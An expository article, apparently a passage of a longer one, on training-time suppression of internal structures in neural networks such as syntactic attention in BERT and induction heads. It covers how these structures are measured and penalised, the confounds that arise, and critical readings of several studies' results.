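# Suppressing internal structure during neural network training: experimental tools and their confounds

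## Why a structure is suppressed while a network is still training

A neural network learns through many thousands of small adjustments to its internal numbers. As it learns, recognisable patterns form inside it, such as a neuron that responds almost only to pictures of one kind of object, or a component that links verbs to their objects. Researchers call such a pattern a structure if they can measure it. To find out what a structure contributes, they can stop it from forming and see how the network turns out. Training-time suppression is any intervention that prevents, weakens or delays a structure while the network is still learning.

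### Training, checkpoints and attention

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Training starts from random weights and repeats the same step. In each training step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a formula turns the errors into a single number called the loss, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so they can later run the network as it was at those steps. A random seed is a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds to distinguish the effects of the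 training setup from chance differences between runs.

Most of the relevant experiments on language use transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For every token, a head computes a row of non-negative attention weights that sum to one, with one weight for each token it can draw on. The head mixes information from those tokens in these proportions and passes the result to later layers. The network computes attention weights afresh for every sentence, and they are separate from its trained weights. In BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, heads can draw on tokens on both sides of the current one. In GPT-style models, which predict the next token, heads draw only on the current token and those before it.

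### Two structures: grammatical attention and induction heads

When the last word of "The bird builds ugly nests" is hidden, a good guess at it depends mostly on *builds*, whose object is missing, and on *ugly*, which describes the missing thing. Suppose an attention head, at the hidden word's position, gives 0.70 of its attention to *builds*, 0.10 each to *ugly* and *bird*, and 0.05 each to *The* and the hidden position itself (these numbers are invented). If the same head favours the governing verb whenever the current word is an object, it has specialised in a grammatical relation. Another head may specialise in adjectives. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this tendency syntactic attention structure (SAS), meaning that attention heads specialise in linking a word to its grammatical neighbours. BERT develops SAS on its own when it trains on ordinary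 text.

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds the earlier *cat*, identifies the token that followed it, and raises the probability that *sat* comes next. This requires two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of *sat* records that *cat* came before it. In the later layer, the induction head matches the second *cat* to that record, attends to *sat*, and copies it to the output. A standard one-layer transformer cannot form an induction head because it has no earlier layer to store this information.

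Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens shown twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must make that following token more likely. The tokens are random so that the model cannot have memorised the sequence. Because the rule works for any tokens, these heads became the leading candidate explanation for in-context learning, which is the use of examples or patterns in the input to predict better without changing the weights.

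### What checkpoints cannot settle

Timing was the first evidence that induction heads and SAS might contribute to new capabilities. Olsson and colleagues compared checkpoints and saw induction heads form in the same narrow window in which in-context learning improved sharply. Chen and colleagues saw SAS spike during a steep drop in BERT's loss, between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and accuracy on a grammar test jump soon afterwards. They call the step at which SAS begins to rise sharply the structure onset, and the step at which grammar accuracy does so the capabilities onset.

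The sequence alone does not establish cause and effect, because a great deal changes in a network during a steep drop in the loss, and a third change could produce both the structure and the capability. The observational evidence is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found no correlation, across runs with different seeds, between the strength of SAS and the model's capabilities. SAS may only have to pass some threshold, after which more of it makes no difference, or it may be a by-product. Looking at more checkpoints will not show which explanation is correct.

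Even good correlational evidence can leave the cause uncertain. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied how well a model's word probabilities predict human reading times. The fit improves early in training, peaks, then stalls or gets worse. Earlier work had placed the peak at about two billion words of training text, but Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that it was caused by the arrival of specialised attention heads. They compared models of several sizes and trained small ones with different batch sizes, so that the heads arrived after very different amounts of text. In three of four collections of reading data, the peak moved with the heads across three orders of magnitude. This is strong evidence against a fixed peak at two billion words, but it is still correlational, as they point out, because changing the batch size shifts everything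 that depends on the number of updates, including the heads.

### What removal from a trained network cannot settle

Test-time ablation is an intervention on a finished network. A researcher switches off a component, typically by setting its output to zero, and measures the capability again without further training. If performance collapses, the network's computation depended on that component in some way.

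Redundancy can hide such a dependence. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on a small matching task and examined the eight heads in its second layer. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head barely changed it. Yet with the other seven switched off, the strongest head reached 98% accuracy. Removing heads only one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered much.

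The damage caused by removing a structure can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues compare some structures to the human tailbone. A pattern might form early and lose its use, but the network could still break without it because other parts have adjusted to its presence. In that case, the collapse reflects brittleness. A component's role can also change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows language models through an early period of below-chance performance and reports that, in one model, a fixed set of heads first harmed performance on the task and later improved it. An ablation result from one checkpoint therefore may not hold at another.

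Even if all of these problems were solved, ablation would not show whether the network needed the structure in order to *learn*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that removing an induction head from the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the capability to develop.

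A structure has trajectory necessity for a capability if the capability fails to develop, or develops worse, when the structure is suppressed during training. Such a claim applies only to the period the experiment covers, because a capability that is missing at the end might have appeared later.

Final necessity concerns the finished computation. A structure has it if the capability fails when someone removes the structure from the trained network.

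Whether a trained network depends on a structure does not show whether it needed that structure to learn. A structure might matter for learning and then become dispensable, like the scaffolding used to build an arch. A finished network might also depend on a component that it could have learned to do without, had the component been absent from the start of training. The same distinction applies to the reading-time puzzle. If the specialised heads themselves worsen the model's fit to human readers, switching them off in a trained model should repair it. If their arrival changes what the model learns next, only preventing them from forming will help. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore ran both experiments, and found clearer, though still partial, support for the second explanation.

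### Where the approach came from

The argument for intervening during training developed in computer vision. Image classification networks contain class-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one class of image than to others. Researchers had long used these neurons to explain what a network does, but ablation studies gave conflicting results about whether they mattered. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) attributed the conflict to the method, writing that ablation measures only the effect of removing a neuron from "a network whose training process assumed the presence ...". They added a term to the loss function that let them increase or decrease selectivity across the network during training.

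In 2022, Olsson and colleagues applied a related idea to transformers, but they promoted a structure instead of suppressing it. They altered the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, and the jump in in-context learning shifted along with the heads. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues switched the selectivity term on at different points in training to find out when suppression did harm. Chen and colleagues used a similar term to suppress SAS in BERT. Singh and colleagues wanted a more direct method than adding a term to the loss, so they borrowed from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control the activity of chosen neurons. Their software fixes chosen activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes an input, while the rest of the network trains.

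The tools now fall into five families:

- A penalty adds to the training loss a term that grows with the strength of the structure, so each update pushes against the structure as well as towards the task.
- Ablation or freezing during training switches a component off, or stops its weights from changing, while the other components go on learning.
- Clamping holds chosen activations at set values throughout training, which can block part of a circuit or supply it ready-made.
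- Data removal takes out the examples from which the network would build the structure, such as repeated sequences in the case of induction heads.
- An architectural constraint alters the design so that the structure cannot form, as when a standard transformer has only one layer and so no room for an induction head.

Methods of suppression don't always fit into one category. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that removes selected directions from every gradient, the list of changes training is about to make to the weights. This resembles freezing, but each frozen direction combines many weights and need not correspond to any one component.

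### The logic of a suppression experiment

Experiments with any of these tools rely on the same inference. The tool is supposed to weaken a structure, and the experimenter wants to learn how that structure affects an outcome, usually a capability. The inference is confounded when the tool also affects the outcome directly, without acting through the structure. Changes produced this way are off-target effects.

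The experimenter trains at least two networks that differ only in whether the suppression tool is applied. In *Mode Dynamics*, for instance, each suppressed run uses the same initial weights and training examples as an ordinary run, and the comparison covers five seeds. The experimenter can also train one network normally for a while, fork it at a checkpoint and apply the tool to one branch. In both designs the experimenter decides which network loses the structure, so a third factor can't be driving both the structure and the outcome, as it can in checkpoint studies. However, the tool may still affect the outcome in ways other than by suppressing the structure.

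A penalty on SAS shows how that arrow arises. If grammar scores fall once the penalty is on, the network may have needed its grammatical heads. But the penalty also takes part in every update, so it may have slowed learning in general, including grammar, by a route that does not pass through SAS. A subtler difficulty arises because attention must sum to one. In the bird sentence, if the penalty pushes the weight on *builds* down from 0.70 to 0.10, the head must put 0.60 somewhere else. *Ugly* is a grammatical neighbour too, so the head can avoid the penalty only by moving that weight to *The*, to *bird* or to the hidden position itself. This replaces the head's old function with a new one, which might itself do harm.

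Compensation is part of the effect of suppressing a structure, not a confound. When a network without SAS learns another way of predicting words, it does so because SAS is missing. If a capability survives suppression, we can therefore conclude only that the network could manage without the structure, given time to adapt, and not that an ordinary network makes no use of it.

A null result may also mean that the tool didn't work. Aoyama and Wilcox raise this possibility about their own runs, where the fit to human readers still declined somewhat. They suppressed two kinds of head as a stand-in for a broader transition that nobody fully understands, and other parts of that transition may still have happened.

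The experimenter can measure how much the structure weakened and how much the outcome changed, but must infer how much of that change came from weakening the structure and how much came from the intervention's other effects.

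## Measuring the structure before and after suppression

To suppress a structure and show that the suppression worked, an experimenter needs to measure the structure at every checkpoint. Measuring an ordinary run first shows when the structure appears and how strong it normally becomes. Measuring the suppressed run at the same steps then shows how much of that strength the tool removed. The standard measures for grammatical heads and induction heads all come from attention weights, so they take little compute, but it's debatable how much they reveal about what the network is doing.

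### Three scores computed from attention

Grammarians can describe a sentence as a set of links from each word to its parent, the word it depends on. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of *ugly* is *nests*, and the parent of *nests* is *builds*. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parent an observer can correctly identify from the network's attention. The score is called "unlabeled" because a link only has to join the right two words to count as correct, whatever the name of their relation.

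Chen and colleagues calculate UAS in three steps. Each head first guesses a parent for each word, by picking the other word with which it has the largest attention weight in either direction. For each grammatical relation, such as verb and object, they then keep the one head whose guesses are most often right. Finally, they pool the guesses of these best heads:

UAS = Σ_R (correct guesses by the best head for relation R) ÷ Σ_R (word pairs in relation R)

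Suppose a test text contains 500 objects, 300 adjectives and 200 subjects, and the best head for each relation finds the parents of 400, 180 and 100 of them, respectively. UAS is then 680 ÷ 1,000, or 0.68. Chen and colleagues actually tested on 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents with known parses.

Picking the best of BERT's 144 heads for each relation inflates the score, because some head will be right fairly often by chance. The baseline should therefore be the UAS of an untrained network. A suppressed network that scores well below this baseline has gone beyond lacking the structure and learned to direct attention away from grammatical neighbours.

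The measurement needs a small change for GPT-style models, since only the later word of a pair can attend to the earlier one. Aoyama and Wilcox point out that this makes the weights hard to compare across positions. The tenth word in a text spreads its attention over ten positions, which get 0.1 each on average, while later words may spread theirs over hundreds, which get about 0.002 each. They rescaled the weights to correct for this and got similar results.

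For induction heads, the usual measure is the prefix-matching score, which uses the repeated random sequence from Olsson and colleagues' definition. If the sequence is *n* tokens long, the score is the average attention weight that a head, working through the second copy, gives to the token that followed the current one in the first:

PMS(h) = (1/n) × Σ α_h(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

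Here α_h(i, j) is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j* in head *h*. With *n* = 50, position 51 repeats position 1, so the head should attend to position 2. Aoyama and Wilcox use 50 tokens, but their printed formula divides the sum of 50 terms by 49, so a perfect head would score 1.02 instead of 1. They use the highest head score as the score for the whole network.

The score doesn't measure the head's output, which is the other half of Olsson and colleagues' definition. A head could attend to the right place without producing a useful output.

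Singh and colleagues needed a measure for a task with right and wrong answers. Their network sees two pictures, each followed by a label, and then a third picture that belongs to the same class as one of the first two. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the correct label is 0. Induction strength is the attention from the final token to the correct label, minus its attention to the incorrect one:

induction strength = α(5, 2) − α(5, 4)

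A head that gives 0.70 of its attention to the right label and 0.20 to the wrong one scores 0.50 (these numbers are also invented). The subtraction matters because a head may attend to labels without favoring the right one. A head that gives 0.45 to each label puts 90% of its attention on labels but correctly scores zero. Singh and colleagues found that a head's induction strength tracked the network's accuracy when all other heads in that layer were turned off. Strength was a poorer guide to the damage from removing a single head, because redundancy among heads largely hid that damage.

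### Dating the onset

Chen and colleagues place the onset at the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply. For a measure *f* and a chosen spacing Δ between checkpoints:

break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The first bracket is the measure's rise just after *t* and the second is its rise just before, so the difference is largest where the measure goes from rising slowly to rising quickly. Aoyama and Wilcox instead take the first checkpoint at which the measure exceeds a fixed threshold, a method they consider less sensitive to small fluctuations.

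The two methods can give different dates for the same curve. All the numbers in this table are invented. The middle columns show a UAS curve from an ordinary run and its change in slope with Δ = 5,000. In the last column, suppression has halved every score without delaying anything.

| Step | UAS, ordinary run | Change in slope | UAS, half-strength run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | – | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
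| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 15,000 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | **0.16** | 0.10 |
| 25,000 | 0.42 | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| 30,000 | 0.60 | −0.14 | 0.30 |
| 35,000 | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| 40,000 | 0.66 | – | 0.33 |

For the ordinary run, break(f, Δ) puts the onset at 20,000 steps, a threshold of 0.25 puts it at 25,000, and a threshold of 0.50 puts it at 30,000. These differences are tolerable if the experimenter uses one rule throughout, but the thresholds are misleading for the half-strength run. Its sharpest bend is still at 20,000 steps, yet its onset under the 0.25 threshold moves from 25,000 to 30,000, so a structure that formed on time but weakly appears to have formed late. Under the 0.50 threshold, it has no onset.

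A single bad measurement can also mislead the bend method. If the checkpoint at 5,000 steps happened to score 0.02 instead of 0.10, the rebound to 0.12 would produce a change in slope of 0.18 at that point. That is more than 0.16, so the onset would move to 5,000 steps. The formula also always returns an answer, because even a nearly flat curve has a sharpest bend somewhere. Chen and colleagues left the onsets unmarked for the network in which they suppressed SAS throughout, because neither was clear. It seems sensible to compute both dates, plot the curve, and distrust any conclusion that depends on which date is used, especially if the onset will be used to decide when to start or stop suppression.

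The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely any rule can date an onset. Aoyama and Wilcox saved early checkpoints at doubling amounts of text, so a recorded onset of 64 million tokens means the actual onset was somewhere between 32 and 64 million.

A sharp rise can also be an artefact of the score. UAS gives full credit when the right word receives the most attention and none when it comes a close second, so a small, smooth shift in attention can change many words from wrong to right at once. Chen and colleagues checked for this by plotting the average attention on the correct word, which has no such threshold, and the jump was still there. It also remained when they replaced the step count with measures of how far the weights had moved, so larger weight updates are unlikely to explain it.

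### Checking suppression with a second measure

Chen and colleagues suppress SAS by penalising attention between grammatically linked words, and then confirm the suppression with UAS, which is computed from the same attention weights. A fall in UAS shows that the penalty changed those weights, but it is much weaker evidence that grammatical information has stopped moving through the network.

Suppose a head gives *builds* 0.40 of its attention and *The* 0.35, and the penalty swaps the two values. UAS now counts the word as wrong, yet the head still gives *builds* almost as much attention as before. The network might also spread the information over several heads or pass it through an intermediate word. Similarly, a network trained to make single neurons less class-selective might encode the class across several neurons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have suppressed a pattern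 closely related to SAS rather than SAS itself.

Measuring the structure on new data makes the check only a little more independent of the penalty. Chen and colleagues applied the penalty to automatically parsed Wikipedia text and measured UAS on newspaper text. This rules out a trick that works only on the training sentences, but the penalty and UAS are still both computed from attention. Aoyama and Wilcox's check was less independent when they suppressed induction heads. They penalised copying on repeated random sequences, because they could not say which repetitions in natural text are similar enough to build the heads. They then checked the result with the prefix-matching score, which also uses repeated random sequences. The score stayed close to zero throughout training, but that alone does not rule out that the network kept copying in ordinary prose.

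A deeper problem is that attention weights may not show what information a head moves. A head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the attended token, so a large weight on a tiny vector moves very little information. In later layers, a word's position also holds information gathered from other words, so attention to *ugly* may retrieve information about *bird*. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a long dispute over whether attention weights are a fair proxy for information flow, including work that scrambled the weights without harming the model's performance. A suppressed network may therefore still use grammar despite a low UAS, and a high UAS does not establish that an ordinary network uses grammar in the way its attention pattern suggests.

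A better second measure tests what the structure does. For an induction head, this could mean testing whether the head's output raises the probability of the token that should come next. Aoyama and Wilcox measured behaviour by scoring their networks on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", than to a minimally different ungrammatical one. They also measured in-context learning as the average loss around the 50th token minus the average loss around the 500th, which is large when earlier text helps the model predict. Suppressing SAS lowered the BLiMP score, and suppressing copying lowered the in-context learning score.

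Aoyama and Wilcox could use this check because they were studying a different outcome, the fit to human reading times. Chen and colleagues were studying BLiMP accuracy itself, so also using it to confirm that SAS was gone would have been circular, with a fall in grammar scores counting as both proof of suppression and its effect. Even for Aoyama and Wilcox, lower scores could partly reflect that the penalty had made the network worse in general.

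The timing of the measurement also matters. Under the weaker of Aoyama and Wilcox's two SAS penalties, UAS rose briefly, then fell almost to zero by the end of training. Someone who measured only the finished network would have concluded that the penalty had completely suppressed the structure, but the structure had formed temporarily and might already have influenced later learning.

### Twenty-five seeds and no correlation

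Chen and colleagues looked for a link between SAS and capabilities in MultiBERTs, a public collection of 25 BERT models trained from different seeds. UAS had no significant correlation with the models' loss or with their BLiMP accuracy. (The R² values they print, −2821 and −317, cannot come from an ordinary fitted line, whose R² on its own data lies between 0 and 1, so only the absence of a significant correlation is safe to use.)

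This is decent evidence that, among ordinary finished models, a higher UAS brings little improvement in grammar, but it is poor evidence about models with no SAS, because the sample probably didn't include any. Five of the 25 models have checkpoints from training, and in those UAS rose sharply and levelled off within the first 20,000 steps. If the other 20 did the same, the comparison covers only networks that already had the structure. With 25 models, a correlation also has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily miss a modest relationship.

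Aoyama and Wilcox conclude from the result that the strength of syntactic attention does not causally explain a model's eventual grammatical ability. That seems right for differences in strength within the normal range, but too strong if it also covers the difference between having syntactic attention and having none. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the idea that SAS only has to pass a threshold. When they *promoted* SAS during training, grammar accuracy rose sharply while UAS was still climbing. In a suppression experiment, then, grammar accuracy need not fall in proportion to UAS. Cutting UAS by a third might not affect grammar, and that would tell us little about the effect of cutting it to zero.

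### Stronger signatures without greater reliance

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether a stronger score means that a network relies more on the structure. They tried to strengthen induction heads by adding snippets to the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. They trained a second group of models on snippets that repeated the 20 tokens in reverse order, a third on a mixture of both kinds, and a baseline group on natural text only.

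They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. Within each size, all four groups had the same architecture and amount of computation, and the main results average three seeds. They measured the heads with a version of the prefix-matching score on sequences of 500 random tokens. These sequences were far longer than the training snippets, so the models could not score well merely because they had been trained on that length.

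At the two smaller sizes, the snippets had roughly the intended effect on the scores. Induction heads appeared about three layers earlier than in the baseline at 0.13 billion weights and about two layers earlier at 0.5 billion. There were also slightly more of them (for the best-performing snippet group, five against three at 0.13 billion and eight against seven at 0.5 billion). The reversed snippets were meant to produce heads that copy backwards but did not, and the highest score for backward copying anywhere was about 0.04.

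To measure how much the finished models relied on induction heads, Sabry and Belz switched off the highest-scoring induction head in every layer and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number of random heads. They measured average accuracy on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list, which the model had to infer from ten examples. The table gives the percentage change in that average, with the change for random heads in brackets.

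| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With repeated snippets | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With a mixture | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

At every size, removing the induction heads hurt the models trained on natural text most in relative terms. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text makes the network depend on a few heads, whereas the snippets create redundant ones.

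The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The smallest baseline model averaged only 5.3% on these tasks, so its 22.6% drop is a loss of 1.2 percentage points, and switching off random heads improved its score by 0.9 points. Differences of that size could well be noise. The billion-weight results are more solid, with the baseline falling by 3.9 points from 20.0%. But at that size the baseline also had the stronger induction signature, with 12 heads showing some induction behaviour against 6 in the best snippet group, so the stronger signature went with the greater reliance. The mismatch between signature and reliance appears mainly in the smaller models, where the measurements are weakest. The snippets also replaced some natural text, as Sabry and Belz acknowledge, and the models trained on them predicted ordinary text worse at every size, so some differences between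 the groups may not come from their induction heads.

If extra induction heads can be spares, a penalty might remove many of them, and most of the score, while the few that remain still provide the same capability. An experimenter can test for this by switching off the highest-scoring heads left in the suppressed network and comparing the damage with that from switching off random heads. If the capability drops further, part of the structure survived and was still in use. It is better to switch off the high-scoring heads together than one at a time, because the heads in Singh and colleagues' network compensated so well for one another.

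## Penalising the structure in the training loss

A penalty has to vary smoothly with the model's parameters, because training adjusts each parameter according to how small changes in it affect the penalty. UAS is unsuitable because a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the score unchanged. Attention weights do vary smoothly, so Chen and colleagues computed their SAS penalty from them.

### The penalty on grammatical attention

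For a text *x*, the network minimises this loss:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ × Σ_i Σ_{j in D(i)} γ(i, j)

γ(i, j) = max_h α_h(i, j) + max_h α_h(j, i)

L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss for filling in hidden words. D(i) is the set of words whose parent is word *i*, so the double sum covers each grammatical link once. As before, α_h(i, j) is the attention weight from word *i* to word *j* in head *h*. Each maximum is over all 144 heads across the layers, and γ is the sum of the maximums for the two directions of attention. The constant λ sets the strength of the term, which suppresses SAS when λ is positive and promotes it when λ is negative.

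Chen and colleagues suppressed SAS with λ = 0.001. The penalty can still be large relative to the loss, because the formula sums over the links in a text instead of averaging them. For example, a text of 512 tokens might contain 400 links. If γ averages 1 across them (its maximum is 2), the penalty adds 0.4 to the loss, which is about 1.8 after 100,000 steps of ordinary training. The same λ would therefore have a different effect on shorter texts, or in code that averages the links.

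The penalty uses the maximum attention weight across heads because heads tend to specialise in particular relations. Suppose that, when the current word is *nests*, one head gives *builds* 0.70 of its attention, a second gives it 0.65, and the rest give it 0.05 each. The penalty depends only on the 0.70, so it pushes down only that head's weight. Once that weight falls below 0.65, the second head has the maximum and the penalty acts on it instead.

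Because the penalty also uses only the maximum across heads, it is no larger when all 144 heads give *builds* 0.10 of their attention than when a single head does. Together, those 144 heads could still carry a good deal of information about the verb. The formula discourages concentrated attention between linked words, which is what SAS means, but it does much less to stop the network from spreading that attention thinly over many heads.

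### Where the removed attention goes

A head first computes a raw score for each word, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into attention weights:

α_k = exp(z_k) ÷ Σ_m exp(z_m)

Suppose a head divides its attention among three words as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the penalty applies to the first word. The gradient tells us how much the penalty would change if each logit rose slightly:

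- For the first word it is λ × 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24λ.
- For the second word it is −λ × 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.18λ.
- For the third word it is −λ × 0.6 × 0.1 = −0.06λ.

The three gradients sum to zero. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it lowers the first and raises the other two, even though the penalty contains no term for them. If one exaggerated step changes the logits by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, the attention weights become about (0.504, 0.383, 0.113). The second word gains 86% of the attention that the first word loses, although it started with only 75% of the attention outside the first word. The penalty therefore favours whichever unpenalised word already had the most attention.

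If the penalty applied to the first two words in this head, the gradient would be λ(0.06, 0.03, −0.09), and all the attention removed from them would go to the third word. Real training adjusts the weights that produce the logits, and the prediction loss also affects those weights, so the actual shifts will differ.

The gradient on the penalised word is λα(1 − α), which is largest when α is 0.5, so the penalty acts most strongly on a head that is partway to specialising. Early in training, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 512 tokens gives each about 0.002, and the gradient is about 0.002λ. For a head that already gives 0.99 of its attention to one word, the gradient is about 0.01λ. The penalty is therefore useful for preventing SAS from forming, but less effective at removing a head that is already sharply specialised.

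The choice of where attention should go can affect learning. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) tests penalties on a transformer that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A network learning this task can memorise its training examples well before it finds a rule that works on new ones. One penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to pull attention towards a chosen pattern. Penalties that only favoured concentrated attention also helped, but the network found the general rule fastest with the KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty specifying where attention should go.

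The penalty on SAS specifies only which words should lose attention. Two runs could therefore shift attention to quite different words, with different effects on what they learn next. An experimenter could avoid this by pulling heads towards a fixed pattern, such as equal attention to every word, but that would also disturb heads unrelated to grammar.

*Grokking as Structural Inference* also reports that, once the network has memorised its training examples, the prediction loss sends almost no gradient back to the attention logits. The prediction loss would then do little to counteract a penalty, so a fixed λ can have a stronger effect late in training than early on. This is a bigger concern for small tasks that a network can solve perfectly than for BERT, whose loss stays well above zero.

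### Suppressing SAS for the whole of training

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base networks under three conditions, with three seeds each: without the extra term, with SAS suppressed throughout, and with SAS promoted throughout. Each step used 256 texts of 512 tokens. They analysed only the first 300,000 of a planned million steps because training became numerically unstable for some seeds after that. They equate 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but 100,000 × 256 × 512 is 13.1 billion, so they presumably meant "billion".

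They measured the prediction loss on held-out text and the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which the network gets some extra training. They also measured accuracy on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each testing a different point of English grammar. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP. The table gives averages over the three seeds, with standard errors.

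| Condition | Steps | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| SAS suppressed | 100,000 | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| SAS promoted | 100,000 | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Ordinary | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| SAS suppressed | 300,000 | 1.76 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
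| SAS promoted | 300,000 | 2.17 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |

Suppression made the network worse at predicting hidden words. At 300,000 steps its loss was 0.21 higher, so the geometric mean probability it gave the correct word was 0.17 instead of 0.21. By then the suppressed network had almost caught up with the ordinary network on GLUE, but on BLiMP its score was only about half as far above chance.

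Chen and colleagues conclude that SAS is necessary for handling complex grammar, but they note that the network eventually comes to represent some of the capabilities in other ways. Since the suppressed network still scored above chance, the result supports trajectory necessity in the weaker sense that grammar develops worse without SAS, not that it fails to develop at all.

A general slowdown in learning does not seem to explain the suppressed network's lower grammar score. The table allows a rough check, because the suppressed network at 300,000 steps had almost the same loss as the ordinary network at 100,000 steps (1.76 against 1.77) and almost the same GLUE score (0.73 against 0.74). Yet the suppressed network scored 0.62 on BLiMP and the ordinary one 0.74. If the penalty had only slowed learning, their grammar scores should have been about the same too.

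The promoted network's result supports the same conclusion. It was much worse than the suppressed network at predicting words, but it scored higher on the BLiMP grammar test (0.77 against 0.62), so general damage can't easily explain the suppressed network's lower score.

Both arguments depend on rather noisy BLiMP averages. The gap of 0.13 between the ordinary and suppressed networks at 300,000 steps is about 1.8 times its standard error. With three seeds in each condition, that ratio would have to be about 2.1 for a one-sided Welch's t-test of the two averages to be significant at the 5% level. Chen and colleagues do mark the smaller gap at 100,000 steps as significant. The differences in prediction loss are far too large to be explained by chance variation between seeds.

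Another concern is that the loss rose whether the extra term discouraged SAS or encouraged it. The amount of SAS that BERT develops on its own may be close to the best amount for predicting words, or any term that forces attention into a pattern may interfere with learning. These three conditions cannot separate the two explanations.

### The alternative strategy

The suppressed network's loss began to fall steeply near step 6,000, well before the drop that starts at around 20,000 steps in ordinary BERT. Chen and colleagues call the earlier drop the alternative strategy onset. They argue that, without SAS, the network learned to predict words from the general content of the surrounding text, including distant words, instead of from local grammar.

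Chen and colleagues' main evidence comes from a test with short fragments. They drew 1,000 documents from their validation data, cut a random run of *n* + 1 tokens from each, hid one token, and recorded the probability the network gave it. In the suppressed network, performance rose first for the longest fragments and then for progressively shorter ones. In ordinary BERT, it appeared to rise for all lengths together at the structure onset. They caution that they had saved fewer checkpoints around that point, so a quick succession of improvements could look simultaneous.

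This is suggestive, but a long fragment contains both nearby and distant words, so better performance on it does not show which ones the network was using. Both networks had also trained only on texts of 512 tokens, so a fragment of a few tokens was unlike their training data, and the suppressed network may have performed worse on unfamiliar input. A sharper test would keep the length fixed and scramble either the nearest words or the most distant ones. If the suppressed network does use the proposed strategy, scrambling the distant words should reduce its performance more than the ordinary network's.

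Chen and colleagues also found that the suppressed network's attention depended less on distance and no longer went mostly to the nearest words. This is weaker evidence for a new strategy, because the penalty moves attention away from grammatical neighbours, which are usually close by. Some shift towards distant words would therefore follow whether or not the network made good use of them.

They also compare the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when attention falls on a few words and high when it is spread evenly. For three words, weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.90, against 1.10 for equal weights. The suppressed network's attention has *higher* entropy according to the paper's text, but *lower* entropy according to the caption of the corresponding plot. "Higher" is probably the mistake, because the text goes on to conclude that attention remained focused on a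 small number of tokens, which would follow only from lower entropy. If so, the suppressed network's attention was still concentrated on particular words, but they were less often the nearest ones.

### Grammar or nearness?

The four grammatical links in "The bird builds ugly nests" join *The* to *bird*, *bird* to *builds*, *ugly* to *nests*, and *nests* to *builds*. Three of these pairs are adjacent, and the fourth is two words apart. A penalty on attention along grammatical links therefore also penalises attention to nearby words. When the previous word happens to be a parent or a dependent, the penalty can act on a head that attends to the previous word regardless of its grammar, just as it can on a head that specialises in adjectives.

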